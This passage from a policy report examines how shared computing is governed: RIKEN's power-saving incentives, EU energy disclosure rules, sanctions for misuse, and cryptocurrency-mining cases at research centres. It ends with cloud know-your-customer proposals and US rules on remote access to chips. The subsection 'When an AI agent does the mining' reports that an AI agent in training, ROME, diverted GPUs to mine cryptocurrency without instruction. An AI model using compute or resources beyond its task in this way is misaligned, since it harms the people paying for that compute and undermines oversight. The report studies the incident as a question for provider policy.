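The standard is the whole machine's average power per server in the previous year. With a standard of 100 watts, a group that used 100,000 node-hours at 80 watts would earn 20,000 points. Groups above the standard earn no points but are not penalised. According to RIKEN's summary of the study, the scheme uses estimated power because individual processors of the same design can differ by 20 to 30 watts. Measured power would penalise users for the chips the scheduler assigned them.

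Groups earn points in the quieter months and spend them in a priority queue at the end of each half-year, when everyone rushes to use hours that are about to expire. RIKEN divides 5% of one month's node-hours among the groups in proportion to their points. In the first round, ordinary jobs waited about an hour in the priority queue and 23 hours elsewhere. In the second round, sequences of large, long jobs waited 81 hours instead of 160, a proportionally smaller gain.

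*Operational experience for energy efficiency on Fugaku and the Next* (Shoji, 2025) reports that average power per server fell 3.7%, from 97.69 watts in the first half of fiscal 2023 to 94.07 in the second, while the number of projects that earned points rose from 161 to 170. Shoji concluded that the scheme works well, but these figures can't prove it because RIKEN ran the scheme in both halves of the year. Average power was also lower in fiscal 2023 than in fiscal 2022, before the scheme began, but the mix of jobs may have changed, and high electricity prices gave RIKEN and its users other reasons to save power. There was also no comparable set of groups without the scheme.

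Changes within the groups are suggestive but have a similar weakness. Most of the ten groups with the worst scores in the first round did better in the second, and the groups with the best scores in the second had done worse in the first. Solorzano and colleagues took this as a sign that groups were learning, but some improvement would have happened anyway, because a group that uses unusually large amounts of power in one half-year will probably use a more typical amount in the next. The settings that users chose are better evidence. Among groups that earned points, the share of jobs that combined a faster clock with a power-saving mode rose from 3% to 27.5%, while it stayed at about 2% among the others.

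Lower power doesn't guarantee lower energy use either. A job that draws 10% less power but takes 12% longer uses slightly more energy. Shoji said that RIKEN still needed to run the same work with and without the power-saving settings. Groups can also earn points under the formula by reserving servers and leaving them idle, which lowers their average power. Those idle hours count against their allocations, which limits the abuse, but the energy charge that Kamatar and colleagues proposed deals with it more directly.

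The study also found that most groups rewarded with access to the priority queue turned off every power control there to get the best performance, while continuing to use the controls for their jobs in other queues. RIKEN had expected some of this and kept the priority queue to less than a tenth of the machine. Some users may never earn much, because their programs don't suit the power-saving settings.

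In fiscal 2024 groups redeemed few of their points, and RIKEN began looking for an easier way for them to do so. In April 2025 it made the faster clock and the power-saving mode together the default for every job. This may achieve more than the points did, because it reaches people who ignore both information and rewards. Groups that earned no points had kept more than 90% of their jobs on the old default. The new setting doesn't suit every program, though. In RIKEN's tests it made one type of calculation faster and more efficient but slowed another without saving any energy.

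### What EU data centres must disclose

Since 2024, European law has required data centre operators, but not the people who run jobs in the centres, to report energy use, water use, renewable supply and reuse of waste heat to a European database every year. The rule covers sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, which is roughly 400 modern GPUs with their servers. A cluster the size of Stanford's Marlowe would fall below that threshold if it had its own building.

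Many operators have reported badly or not at all. In the first round, Czech data centres supplied no data and only about one in six of the expected Irish ones reported, with no known consequences for failing to report, according to the Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe*. About a third of operators had submitted complete data, according to Digital Watch's *Cloud and AI growth fuels EU push for greener data centres*. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* reported that some operators didn't have the figures.

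The next round, which covered 2024, had similar gaps. Uptime Institute (2025) found that 27% of facilities in the Dutch data gave no figures for total energy and computing energy. Those facilities had 48% of the floor space, so any total based on the others would miss much of the industry. Uptime Institute (2026) added that concerns about confidentiality had compromised the second round across the EU.

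The European Commission now wants to turn the data into a public label. It published its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) on 21 September. Parliament and the member states had two months to examine the rules before they could enter into force, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the July draft, which grades each site from A to G on PUE and on water use. A site needs a PUE of 1.15 or less for an A and gets a G above 1.90. The database must issue the first labels by 15 August 2027.

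These rules cover disclosure and set no minimum standard for data centres. The Commission is preparing such standards separately. Its consultation closes on 14 December 2026, and it plans a proposal for the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

The label will show very little about how people use a machine. PUE compares the building's overhead with the energy its computers consume, whatever they are computing. A hall full of GPUs mining cryptocurrency could get an A if its cooling was efficient. Wasteful jobs can improve the grade, because they add to the computing energy while some of the overhead stays fixed. The Commission may add measures of the equipment's own performance in its review of the scheme, due by the end of 2028. Outsiders can't easily find out how a site's machines are used, because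 the March draft kept all data on individual sites confidential except what the label shows, as the law firm Philip Lee explained.

Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) criticise figures like PUE more broadly in *Plateau That Never Comes*. They examined the sustainability reports of five large companies, including Google, Microsoft and AWS, and found that the companies emphasised efficiency and clean electricity while their total consumption grew. Efficiency can encourage that growth, because people use more computing when it is cheaper. On a shared cluster with a queue, jobs that finish sooner make room for other jobs, so the electricity bill may not fall. Allocating kilowatt-hours would partly address this by limiting how much electricity each project can use. A team that became more efficient could then do more research with the same electricity.

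### Energy documentation under the EU AI Act

Article 53 and Annex XI of the EU AI Act require companies and other bodies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market to document the known or estimated energy consumption of the model, rather than of a data center. They must give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. The duty began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce it began a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

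A developer that trained on shared AI compute may have to rely on the provider for its energy figure, but Discoverer's accounting system, for example, doesn't track energy. The Act allows an estimate based on the computing resources used. A run of 69,000 GPU-hours, about the size at which the Commission treats a model as general-purpose, would come to 48 megawatt-hours on chips rated at 700 watts, not counting servers and cooling. The true figure could be much lower, since typical jobs on Polaris drew only about a quarter of the GPUs' maximum power. Providers could make the documentation far more accurate by reporting each project's energy use along with its node-hours.

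This documentation might occasionally expose misuse. Suppose a start-up reports that training its model took 60 megawatt-hours, but the cloud time it paid for accounts for only 20. The rest may have come from computing time awarded to a professor for academic work. To notice this, someone would have to see the documentation, the cloud bills and the award together. The AI Office can request the documentation, but the computing centre that awarded the time has no right to see it.

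### What energy data can reveal about forbidden uses

Energy data are most useful when they contradict another record. If the scheduler lists a server as idle but its meter shows two kilowatts, somebody is running work outside the queue, perhaps someone mining cryptocurrency or a member of staff with administrator access. The provider needs a reading for each server, because a few busy GPUs would not stand out from the normal variation in a whole building's consumption.

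A project's energy use can also be inconsistent with its proposal. A group that asked for GPUs to test code and view results should draw little power most of the time. If its servers run near maximum power for two weeks, staff have a reason to ask what changed. The tests may well have succeeded and the group moved on to training, which some providers would approve.

The drug-binding group would pass this check. If training, tests and crashed runs all draw about 2.4 kilowatts per server, its 10,000 node-hours use 24,000 kilowatt-hours, the amount staff would have predicted from the proposal. The start-up's language model used 4,800 of those, but a protein model of similar size would have used about the same. An energy total also would not reveal a forbidden purpose such as weapons development.

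An energy charge would slightly deter some kinds of misuse. Suppose a provider sets its budgets for jobs that run at half of maximum power. Under the formula of Kamatar and colleagues, such a job is charged 75% of the maximum hourly rate, while a cryptocurrency miner running at full power is charged 100%. The miner's budget would therefore last only three quarters of the intended hours. However, a team training an approved model at full power would be charged the same higher rate.

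Disclosure to the PI may be more useful than disclosure to the provider. A monthly statement of the drug-binding group's energy use by member would show the PI that one postdoctoral researcher had used a fifth of the total, although a breakdown of node-hours would show the same thing.

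## Sanctions and records of past misuse

Suppose the PI of the drug-binding group reads that statement and asks about the missing fifth, and the postdoctoral researcher admits to training a model for a friend's start-up. The PI tells the provider, whose staff must now decide how to respond to a breach they could not have confirmed from their usage records alone.

### Discoverer's penalty ladder

Discoverer staff would choose from seven sanctions, which Kolev lists roughly from mildest to most severe. Several would have little effect in this case.

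| Sanction | Effect on the drug-binding group |
|---|---|
| Written warning to the PI or user | Costs the group nothing, but makes a second breach harder to excuse |
| Cancelled jobs | None, because the start-up's model has finished training |
| Reduced allocation or scheduling rights | None, unless the group has another award, because it has used all its hours |
| Blocked storage | Keeps the model from the start-up, if nobody has copied it yet |
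| Suspended accounts, for a time or permanently | Stops the postdoctoral researcher, and colleagues too if staff suspend the whole group |
| Revoked access | Ends the group's use of the machine |
| Effect on later applications | Weakens the PI's next proposal, although the PI didn't know |

PetaSC chooses a penalty from this list according to severity and doesn't have to start at the top. The policy doesn't mention repeat offences. A student who ran one unapproved job could expect a warning, while someone who sold logins might lose access at once. But Kolev ties only a few penalties to particular offences. For example, staff may ban users who overload the database of job records with pointless queries. Mining and resale harm other users far more but have no stated starting penalty, so two members of staff could treat the same breach very differently.

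Blocking access to storage matters more for AI than for most other computing, because the user wants the trained model, which is a file. PetaSC may quarantine data that don't fit the project's purpose, make them read-only, or delete them after giving notice where practicable. Quarantine suits an unauthorized training run best, because a user can still copy a read-only file, and notice of deletion gives the user time to do so. PetaSC may skip the notice when it has to protect the machine or comply with the law.

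The list includes no fine or charge for the misused hours. If the start-up already has its model, PetaSC can punish the people involved but can't easily take back what they gained.

### Acting on suspicion at Isambard-AI

Under the Isambard-AI terms, sanctions depend more on how sure the provider is that a user broke the rules. In the April 2026 version, the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing may suspend access if it "seems to us and/or UKRI" that a user is breaking the terms, and then discuss the matter with the PI. It may stop a program or slow a data transfer when necessary to protect the machine, other users' work or its own legitimate interests. To end access for a breach, it must "reasonably determine" that the breach was material. It can also end access over a security risk or possible harm to other users' data, even if nobody has broken a rule.

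Bristol is right to ask for less evidence before a suspension than before a termination, since it can reverse a suspension. But the terms set no time limit on suspensions. A six-week suspension would take half of a three-month Gateway award, and the terms don't require Bristol to give the time back if the suspicion proves wrong.

Bristol's contract is with the user's institution, so its strongest power, read literally, lets it close all of a university's accounts after one user commits a material breach. Bristol would be very unlikely to do this over a student's side project, but the possibility gives the university a reason to deal with the student itself. Bristol can also sue the institution for losses, including damage to Bristol's reputation, while PetaSC's list includes no way to recover money.

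### Penalties for unused hours

Because PetaSC treats unjustified under-use as misuse, a team that falls far behind on its usage could in principle get the same kind of record as a cryptocurrency miner. LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, takes back unused time without accusing teams of misuse. Under LUMI's *Resource cut-off policy* (2026), which follows a EuroHPC JU decision, a project's allocation is cut to 60% of its original size after six months unless the project has used more than 40%. The rule applies to regular and extreme-scale projects but not industrial ones. Teams get at least a month's notice.

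The rule is sensible because teams that start late tend to crowd the machine in their last months, and hours that nobody will use could go to someone else. LUMI also encourages teams that can't use their time to report this early so that the people who allocate it can revise the award.

But the sharp threshold can reward waste. For example, a project with 100,000 GPU-hours that has used 35,000 after six months has its total cut to 60,000, which leaves 25,000. If the team runs slightly more than 5,000 hours of pointless jobs before the deadline, it avoids the cut and has almost 60,000 left.

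| Hours used before the deadline | Left after the cut | Pointless hours needed to avoid the cut | Left after wasting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 20,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 35,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 60,000 |

A team with an allocation *A* that has used *u* hours has 0.6*A* − *u* left after the cut. If it wastes 0.4*A* − *u* hours to reach the threshold, it has 0.6*A* left, a gain of *u* hours. A team that never started therefore gains nothing. A team just below the threshold can save almost 0.4*A* hours by wasting very few. The temptation is greatest for active teams that are a few weeks late, which are probably not the ones LUMI most wants to catch.

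A team has no reason to do this if the hours left after the cut would cover its remaining work. Most researchers would probably also dislike running pointless jobs while colleagues wait. But a late team can instead repeat an old experiment with more random seeds, which looks like ordinary research and has a little value. No one appears to have published figures on how LUMI's users respond.

LUMI could remove the incentive by taking back only the shortfall. The team with 35,000 hours used would then lose 5,000 and have 60,000 left, the same as if it had wasted 5,000. But LUMI would recover only 5,000 hours for other projects instead of 40,000. The policy could also adopt PetaSC's exception for teams with a good reason, such as a dataset that arrived four months late.

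### Miners on research machines

In the best-documented case of misuse, a researcher ran programs that mined bitcoin at a supercomputing centre funded by NSF, according to the *Closeout Memorandum* (2021) from NSF's Office of Inspector General. Staff noticed one weekend that the researcher's account had an open connection to a site outside the United States. They cut the connection and checked whether someone had stolen the account. The researcher replied that he had started the programs himself as part of his research.

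The centre alerted the other NSF supercomputing centres, and one of them found that he had mined there too, from his home and office computers in another state. Both centres stopped his jobs and froze his entire research group's accounts. His home institution then discovered that he had mined a second currency, Litecoin, on its own machines.

The researcher had produced about 78 bitcoins with computing that cost more than $152,000. The first report to Congress on the case, dated March 2014 and now online as NSF OIG's *OIG SAR 50* (2022), valued the coins at between $8,000 and $10,000, or little more than $100 each, presumably the price when he mined them. When Fox News reported the case in 2014, a bitcoin cost about $653, so the 78 would have been worth about $51,000. He now described his programs as tests, but neither university had authorised any. Both universities also noted that he might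 have tried to hide his activity, for example by reaching one machine through a mirror site in Europe.

NSF suspended him government-wide, which barred him from new awards from any federal agency during the investigation. The September 2014 report, online as NSF OIG's *OIG SAR 51* (2024), found too little evidence of criminal intent. It recommended debarring him for three years, recovering the computing costs, and treating the bitcoins as program income (revenue from a funded project, which NSF could claim).

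NSF proposed debarring the researcher but then agreed to a milder penalty of an 18-month voluntary exclusion and 100 hours of community service. According to NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018), an auction of the coins returned almost $820,000 to NSF, more than five times the cost of the computing. NSF profited only because the price of bitcoin had risen so much in the four years since the first report.

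In January 2018, a contractor began work for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, with access to its servers for data archiving and software support. CSIRO noticed that its systems were seriously impaired and called the police, who searched his home in March, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020). Police charged him in May 2019, according to iTnews' *CSIRO IT contractor spared jail for mining Monero on supercomputer*. He pleaded guilty, and in September 2020 a court sentenced him to 15 months, to be served in the community, with 300 hours of community service.

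The harshest penalty came from Russia. Three employees of the nuclear weapons centre in the closed city of Sarov mined bitcoin on idle computers, mostly at night, between May and September 2017. ForkLog reported that they alerted the centre's security staff by trying to connect a supercomputer, which the centre kept offline, to the internet. The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Engineer Fined for Mining Bitcoin at Top-Secret Lab* (2019) reported that the city court fined one man 450,000 roubles for attempted mining. A few weeks later, The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019) reported that the court had given the second a four-year suspended sentence and sent the third to a penal colony for three years and three months.

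| Case | Cost or damage | Value of the coins | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF centres, per NSF OIG | More than $152,000 | $8,000 to $10,000 at first valuation | Four years from the first report to the recovery of the money |
| CSIRO, per Australian Federal Police | At least A$76,000 | About A$9,400 | Two and a half years from the search to the sentence |
| Sarov, per The Moscow Times | $17,700 | Not reported | Two years from the end of the mining to the last sentence |

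The Sarov mining caused about a ninth as much damage as the American case, but it led to the only prison term that anyone had to serve in custody. The weapons laboratory setting probably explains this better than the amount of damage does. The third man's convictions included illegal access to computer information and spreading a computer virus, and connecting a weapons laboratory's machine to the internet is dangerous whatever program it runs.

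The American and Australian cases show that criminal law can be hard to apply to insiders. The NSF researcher had valid accounts at both centres, and investigators didn't find enough evidence of unauthorised access to justify a prosecution. The CSIRO contractor also had legitimate access, but he was charged with modifying data without authorisation and so impairing the system. A provider therefore can't count on the courts to punish a member who uses a valid account for the wrong purpose, and its own rules may be the only ones that clearly apply.

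Providers also act much faster than courts. The first American centre cut the researcher's connection as soon as it saw the problem, while the formal penalties took years. A project with a one-year allocation would normally end before any court ruled.

### When an AI agent does the mining

None of those machines was an AI cluster. A newer case involves AI training, though no person set out to mine cryptocurrency. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained an AI agent called ROME by letting it carry out tasks and run code. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder, but then found that the times of the alerts matched episodes in its training logs when the agent was running code.

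The agent had diverted GPUs from its own training to cryptocurrency mining, although no prompt had mentioned mining and the tasks didn't require it. The team reported that the agent had actually used its GPUs to mine, while Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) described an attempt. The team bore the cost, so no other user had a reason to complain.

If an agent mined cryptocurrency on a shared research machine without its team intending it to, the University of Arizona and Purdue would hold the account holder responsible, as they do for anything an agent does. PetaSC would probably find a breach too, because its ban on mining, unlike its rule against degrading the service, is not limited to deliberate acts. If it did, the team's lack of intent could affect only the choice of penalty.

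A reasonable provider would stop the jobs, warn the team, and let training resume once the team had isolated the agent properly. If the team restarted without doing so, it would be knowingly risking other people's computing time, and a heavier sanction would be fair. Counting incidents would be a poor way to set sanctions. The ROME alerts recurred over several runs while the team was still looking for the cause, and a provider that treated each alert as a new offence could have permanently excluded the team over a single unsolved fault.

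The case also gives human miners a new excuse, since they can blame an agent and the firewall can't tell the difference. The team's own record of the agent's actions pointed to the agent, so a provider could ask anyone who blames an agent to produce the logs. Providers should also reward teams that come forward. The public knows about ROME because the people who trained it described the incident in a paper, and they might have been less open if doing so had given them a lasting record of misuse.

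### Why these cases can't give a rate

The number of known cases depends on three things:

published cases = breaches × share that staff detect × share of those that become public

The number of breaches on shared AI compute cannot be estimated reliably from public cases, because nobody knows what share of breaches staff detect or what share of those they publish. Three public cases would mean six breaches if staff detected half and published all of those, but 300 if they detected one in ten and published one in ten of those. The number of users at risk is also uncertain.

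The known cases are also unrepresentative because they all involve cryptocurrency. In one, Fox News reported, a Harvard researcher lost access to the university's cluster after mining Dogecoin. Mining needs an outside connection and can leave coins that investigators can count. A postdoctoral researcher can train a language model for a friend without such a connection, and the training produces no coins. The lack of official cases about unapproved AI models is therefore weak evidence that such models are rare.

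NSF's inspector general keeps much better statistics on plagiarism and invented data, but they have the same problem. The office received 974 allegations of research misconduct between October 2007 and March 2018, of which 795 concerned plagiarism or intellectual theft. It warned that these were only a subset of all misconduct and that its own searches for plagiarism had inflated the figures in some years, so a rise in cases could reflect more searching rather than more misconduct.

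A low count is just as hard to interpret. NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) covers the six months to March 2026 and describes no investigation into stolen computing time. There may have been no theft, or the computing centres may have dealt with it themselves. Warnings and cancelled jobs rarely leave any public trace. The Moscow Times' *Russia busts crypto miners at secret nuclear weapons lab* reports that the Sarov institute claimed such misuse was frequent at Russian companies with a lot of computing power. The institute gave no figures in that account, and it had an obvious interest in appearing typical.

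Providers could learn more from random audits, which, unlike court cases, would include projects that never set off an alarm. Suppose staff picked 200 projects at random, asked each PI to show what the largest jobs had produced, and found unapproved work in four. The estimated rate of misuse would be 2% of projects, with a plausible range from about 0.5% to 5%. This would be a minimum, because some people would still hide unapproved work successfully.

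### Evidence and appeals

PetaSC records only "confirmed misuse", but its policy doesn't state who confirms a breach or how strong the evidence must be. The standard of evidence can decide the outcome. In a plagiarism case that NSF OIG described in 2018, a university made no finding because it demanded stronger evidence than its own policy required. The policy required only a preponderance of the evidence, the ordinary test of whether something is more likely than not. NSF OIG re-examined the case and concluded that the researcher had knowingly plagiarised.

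"More likely than not" would be a reasonable minimum standard of proof for a misuse record too, with stronger evidence required before a permanent exclusion. An automatic alarm alone would rarely meet that standard, because most alarms about rare breaches are false. A provider that recorded every alarm would mostly be recording innocent people.

Hearing from the accused takes little effort and sometimes changes the result. In one investigation described in the 2026 report, a university had examined 16 allegations against a PI, and the PI's reply persuaded NSF OIG to drop one of them. The bitcoin miner's explanation failed, but asking for it ruled out a stolen account and gave investigators a statement to compare with what the programs were doing.

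Appeals at PetaSC follow the procedure in the relevant call or contract, so two people who commit the same breach may have different appeal rights if they got their compute hours by different routes. The acceptable-use policy itself sets no deadline for appeals and doesn't say who hears them. Bristol's Access Terms contain no appeal procedure. They provide for a prompt response to complaints, and legal disputes go to the courts of England and Wales, which are of little use to a student who has lost two weeks of a three-month award.

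Federal debarment in the United States involves several steps and a separate appeal. That would be too slow for most computing centres, but they could have a manager who took no part in the original decision review it within a week or two. The provider could then return any hours that the user lost to a mistaken suspension. If a job threatens the machine, the provider can immediately stop it and hear the user's argument afterwards.

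### Who carries the record

The two American centres had good reason to freeze the accounts of the miner's whole group, because they didn't yet know who was involved. But the justification weakens as the facts become clear, and each further week of the freeze mainly hurts colleagues who did nothing wrong.

A misuse record can hurt them for much longer. PetaSC may take it into account in decisions about the same PI or "user group", a term its policy doesn't define. In the drug-binding case, the record could count against the PI, who knew nothing about the misuse, and a doctoral student who joined a year later. The postdoctoral researcher, the only person who broke the rule, might move to another university and apply as the PI of a new group. On a literal reading, the record wouldn't count against that application, because both the PI and the group would be different.

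Group liability gives colleagues a reason to object to a side project, but it also discourages them from reporting one. If a PI who reports a postdoctoral researcher's breach gets a mark for it, the PI's safest course is to tell the researcher to stop, without reporting the breach. PetaSC requires users to report suspected violations promptly, but its policy doesn't promise leniency to those who do. PetaSC could record a breach against the person who committed it, and against the PI only if the PI knew about it, took part or ignored clear signs.

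### How long a record lasts and who sees it

PetaSC sets no end date for its misuse records, but it may delete the job records that support them six months after a project expires. A PI who applies again five years later could face a misuse record that nobody can check any more. PetaSC should at least keep the job records for every confirmed breach for as long as it keeps the misuse record.

Users can ask PetaSC to correct or erase their account data, which the policy defines as a name and an email address. The policy has no similar procedure for misuse records. European data protection law gives people a general right to have inaccurate information about themselves corrected, but that right is easier to use for a wrong date than for a disputed judgement about whether a job fitted a proposal.

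Federal research penalties in the United States usually have a fixed length. The debarments that NSF OIG recommended or reported in 2014 ran for one, three or five years. Some researchers then had to certify for a further period that their proposals were honest, and their institutions had to give assurances. A compute provider could similarly let a minor breach expire after a year or two, and could give someone who had sold access a small allocation and closer checks when they first return.

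Providers gain a lot from sharing information during an incident. The second American centre found bitcoin mining on its own machine because the first had raised the alarm. A lasting shared list of past misuse is harder to justify. NSF's government-wide suspension shows that one body's decision can apply to many others, but it rests on formal procedures that a university cluster doesn't have. People can also evade such exclusions. NSF OIG reported that a non-profit's director received federal money while debarred, after falsely certifying that he wasn't.

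Because providers' rules differ, a shared entry marked only "misuse" could mean mining at one centre, defence research that another centre welcomes, or, on Discoverer, a failure to use enough hours. Each entry would need to record what the person did, how the provider knew, whether there was an appeal and when the entry expires. PetaSC's policy provides for using its records in allocation decisions but doesn't mention passing them to other providers. Unless providers exchange such records, someone excluded from one research machine can apply to another whose operator doesn't know about the breach, or rent GPUs from a commercial cloud.

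## Commercial clouds: contract rules and duties set by governments

Commercial cloud customers only have to accept the terms and pay, without submitting the research proposal required for a research machine.

### What changes when the user pays

Commercial clouds don't approve projects, so they have no rule that keeps customers within a project's scope. A customer who rents GPUs for a protein model can train a chatbot on them the next day, unless the contract bans the chatbot itself. Much of what a public centre treats as misuse is allowed on a commercial cloud. Most customers are doing commercial work, and those who leave GPUs idle waste their own money. If the drug-binding group had rented its 10,000 node-hours, the start-up's language model would have been a matter between the university and its postdoctoral researcher, because the cloud company would have been paid in full. A cloud company's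 rules mainly have to deal with fraud and harm to outsiders.

The provider also knows less about what its customers use the compute for. It can see who pays and how much they use, but it has no proposal to compare with the usage. Customers store trade secrets, medical records and other people's data on its machines, and they expect it not to look. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in September 2025 that the company doesn't open customers' content even when investigating a possible breach of its terms.

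Closing a large customer's account also loses a cloud provider income. A customer who rented 750 H200s all year at AWS's July 2026 price of $5.97 an hour would pay about $39 million. Large customers usually negotiate discounts, but the provider would still lose a lot of income by closing such an account, whereas a public centre that suspends a project gives the time to the next team in the queue. A cloud company's reputation with its staff and its other customers gives it a reason to close the account despite the loss.

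A cloud provider's customer may not be the user. Reselling compute breaks the rules on most research machines but is a normal business in the cloud. The Singapore company Megaspeed, for example, supplies computing power to Chinese companies from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The chip maker, the owner of the building, the reseller and the company training the model can be four separate firms, each of which knows only its immediate customer.

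### What Microsoft's contract forbids

Customers of Microsoft's cloud, Azure, accept an acceptable-use policy and an AI Code of Conduct. According to Microsoft's statement on its work in Israel (2025), these documents prohibit customers from using its cloud and AI services to harm people or organisations, or to affect individuals in ways the law prohibits. They also require customers to follow responsible practices such as human oversight and access controls.

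These rules restrict uses according to their effect, while Discoverer's mostly require that the work match the proposal. The difference is clearest in military work. PetaSC expects to refuse it under standard access, and NERSC bars it. Microsoft supplies Israel's defence ministry with software, cloud services and AI tools such as translation, on what it describes as standard commercial terms. Read literally, a ban on harming individuals would exclude much of what armies do, but in practice its meaning for a defence ministry depends on how Microsoft interprets it.

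The company is more specific about surveillance. Its standard terms prohibit storing phone calls obtained through broad or mass surveillance of civilians. This prohibition doesn't cover a police force that records one suspect's calls under a warrant, but the company doesn't say in its statement how many people a programme must cover before it counts as mass surveillance.

A rule against harm does little to restrict cryptocurrency mining or the resale of computing time. A miner who pays for computing time takes nothing from anyone else, so a cloud company that wants to restrict mining needs a separate clause. It has good reason to add one, because thieves mine on hijacked accounts and leave the account owner or the provider with the bill. A rule against harm also allows customers to train an AI model unless the model or its use does harm.

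A cloud company can suspend a customer for breaking its terms without waiting for a court or regulator. The contract still has to specify how much evidence justifies suspension, and it is harder to prove that a customer caused "harm" than that it mined cryptocurrency.

### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues argued that governments could use compute providers as intermediaries, much as they already use airlines and banks. An airline, for example, keeps passenger records, checks identities and refuses to board people who break certain rules. The researchers proposed four comparable roles for compute providers and assessed how feasible each was in 2024.

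| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility in 2024, per Heim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models and data from theft | Good enough against opportunists, not against skilled and persistent attackers |
| Record keeper | Keeps data on customers and how much computing they use | High, since providers already do this |
| Verifier | Checks identities, the type of workload and the amount of computation | Likely for large jobs, but not for the code or data used |
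| Enforcer | Limits or ends access | High for a whole account, but not yet for one particular model |

Security belongs on the list because someone who steals a finished model doesn't need to train one, and so avoids the checks on large training runs. The other three roles build on one another. Record keeping only requires the provider to store what it collects anyway. Verification requires it to compare those records with what the customer has declared, and enforcement requires it to act on the result.

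Heim and colleagues wanted to keep verification and enforcement distinct. A provider might cut off a customer because of information from the police, without detecting anything itself. It might also find a breach and report it while leaving the job running. The distinction is useful because the two tasks need different safeguards. A customer can deal with a mistaken question in an hour, but a mistaken shutdown can ruin a training run.

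Some of the largest AI developers own their data centres or work closely with a company that does. If the rules covered only outside customers, such a developer could escape them by calling its training "internal" use. Heim and colleagues therefore proposed applying the same duties to providers' own AI work. In principle, that closes the loophole, but the company would be checking its own compliance, so a regulator would need some way to inspect the records.

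### From opening an account to a report

Under the proposal, a know-your-customer check would involve very little at first. If a new AI company rents eight GPUs with a credit card, the name, billing address and payment record the provider already has would normally be enough, because the company is far too small for the closer checks.

Two years later the company asks for 20,000 GPUs. The provider now has to establish which legal entity is signing the contract and who owns it. A certificate from Singapore's company register isn't enough if the parent is in Beijing. The provider also checks the company and its owners against official lists such as the US Entity List, which names foreign organisations that face special export restrictions. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the country's export controls on chips, also publishes warning signs that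 sellers should look for in a transaction or a buyer's behaviour.

The provider then asks what the company intends to run. If the law requires developers to notify the government before a very large training run, the provider can demand proof of that notice before granting access to the machines. This is one of the more practical ideas in the proposal, because the provider only has to check a document, not judge whether the model is dangerous.

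Suppose the company declares that it will train several small models. If one job then occupies all 20,000 GPUs for two months, the usage records contradict the declaration. The provider asks for an explanation, as a bank would about an odd transfer. If the explanation is poor, the provider can slow the job, reduce its chips or stop it, and can refer the case to a regulator with the legal power to demand code and data.

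Heim and colleagues distinguished keeping information from reporting it. They thought that in many cases providers should hand records over only when existing law requires it, for example under a warrant, so most records would stay with the provider. Routine reports would suit a few activities, such as large training runs. Occasional spot checks might be enough for less risky customers.

Each step depends on the one before. If the first check identifies a reseller, every later record describes the reseller, and the provider may be monitoring thousands of unrelated users as if they were one customer. Resellers therefore have to identify their own large customers and be able to show the provider that they did. A customer can also lie about its purpose and still pass every identity check.

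### American law in late 2026

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have turned much of this into a legal duty. According to Blank Rome's *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations*, American companies that rent out computing infrastructure would have had to identify their foreign customers and report when one trained a highly capable AI model.

The legal basis for the identity checks was a January 2021 executive order against malicious cyber activity. The training reports were based on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have finalized either requirement, so American clouds still seem to have no general duty to report a foreign customer's training run.

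Export control has since become the main route, although for years it didn't cover rented computing capacity. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing such capacity through a cloud fell outside its rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country.

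The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to narrow this gap in 2026. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made licences for certain chip exports to China depend partly on whether the recipient checks its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. In May, BIS (2026) issued guidance reminding exporters that chips for companies with a Chinese parent need a licence wherever the chips are going, but it didn't require genuine data-centre operators to stop what they were already doing.

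The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), was much stricter. Under it, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS decides applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop.

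The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, as an H100 roughly does, has a TPP of 1,000 × 16, or 16,000. The limit therefore equals about 750 such chips, three times as many as Stanford's Marlowe has.

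Data centres and chip exporters must also investigate their customers, including their indirect owners, which amounts to a know-your-customer (KYC) duty. The main penalty is losing future chip supplies. Operators that already served such companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre that bought its chips for local customers also needs a licence if it later provides Chinese customers with more than the limit. The law firm thinks some of the rule's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal could be challenged.

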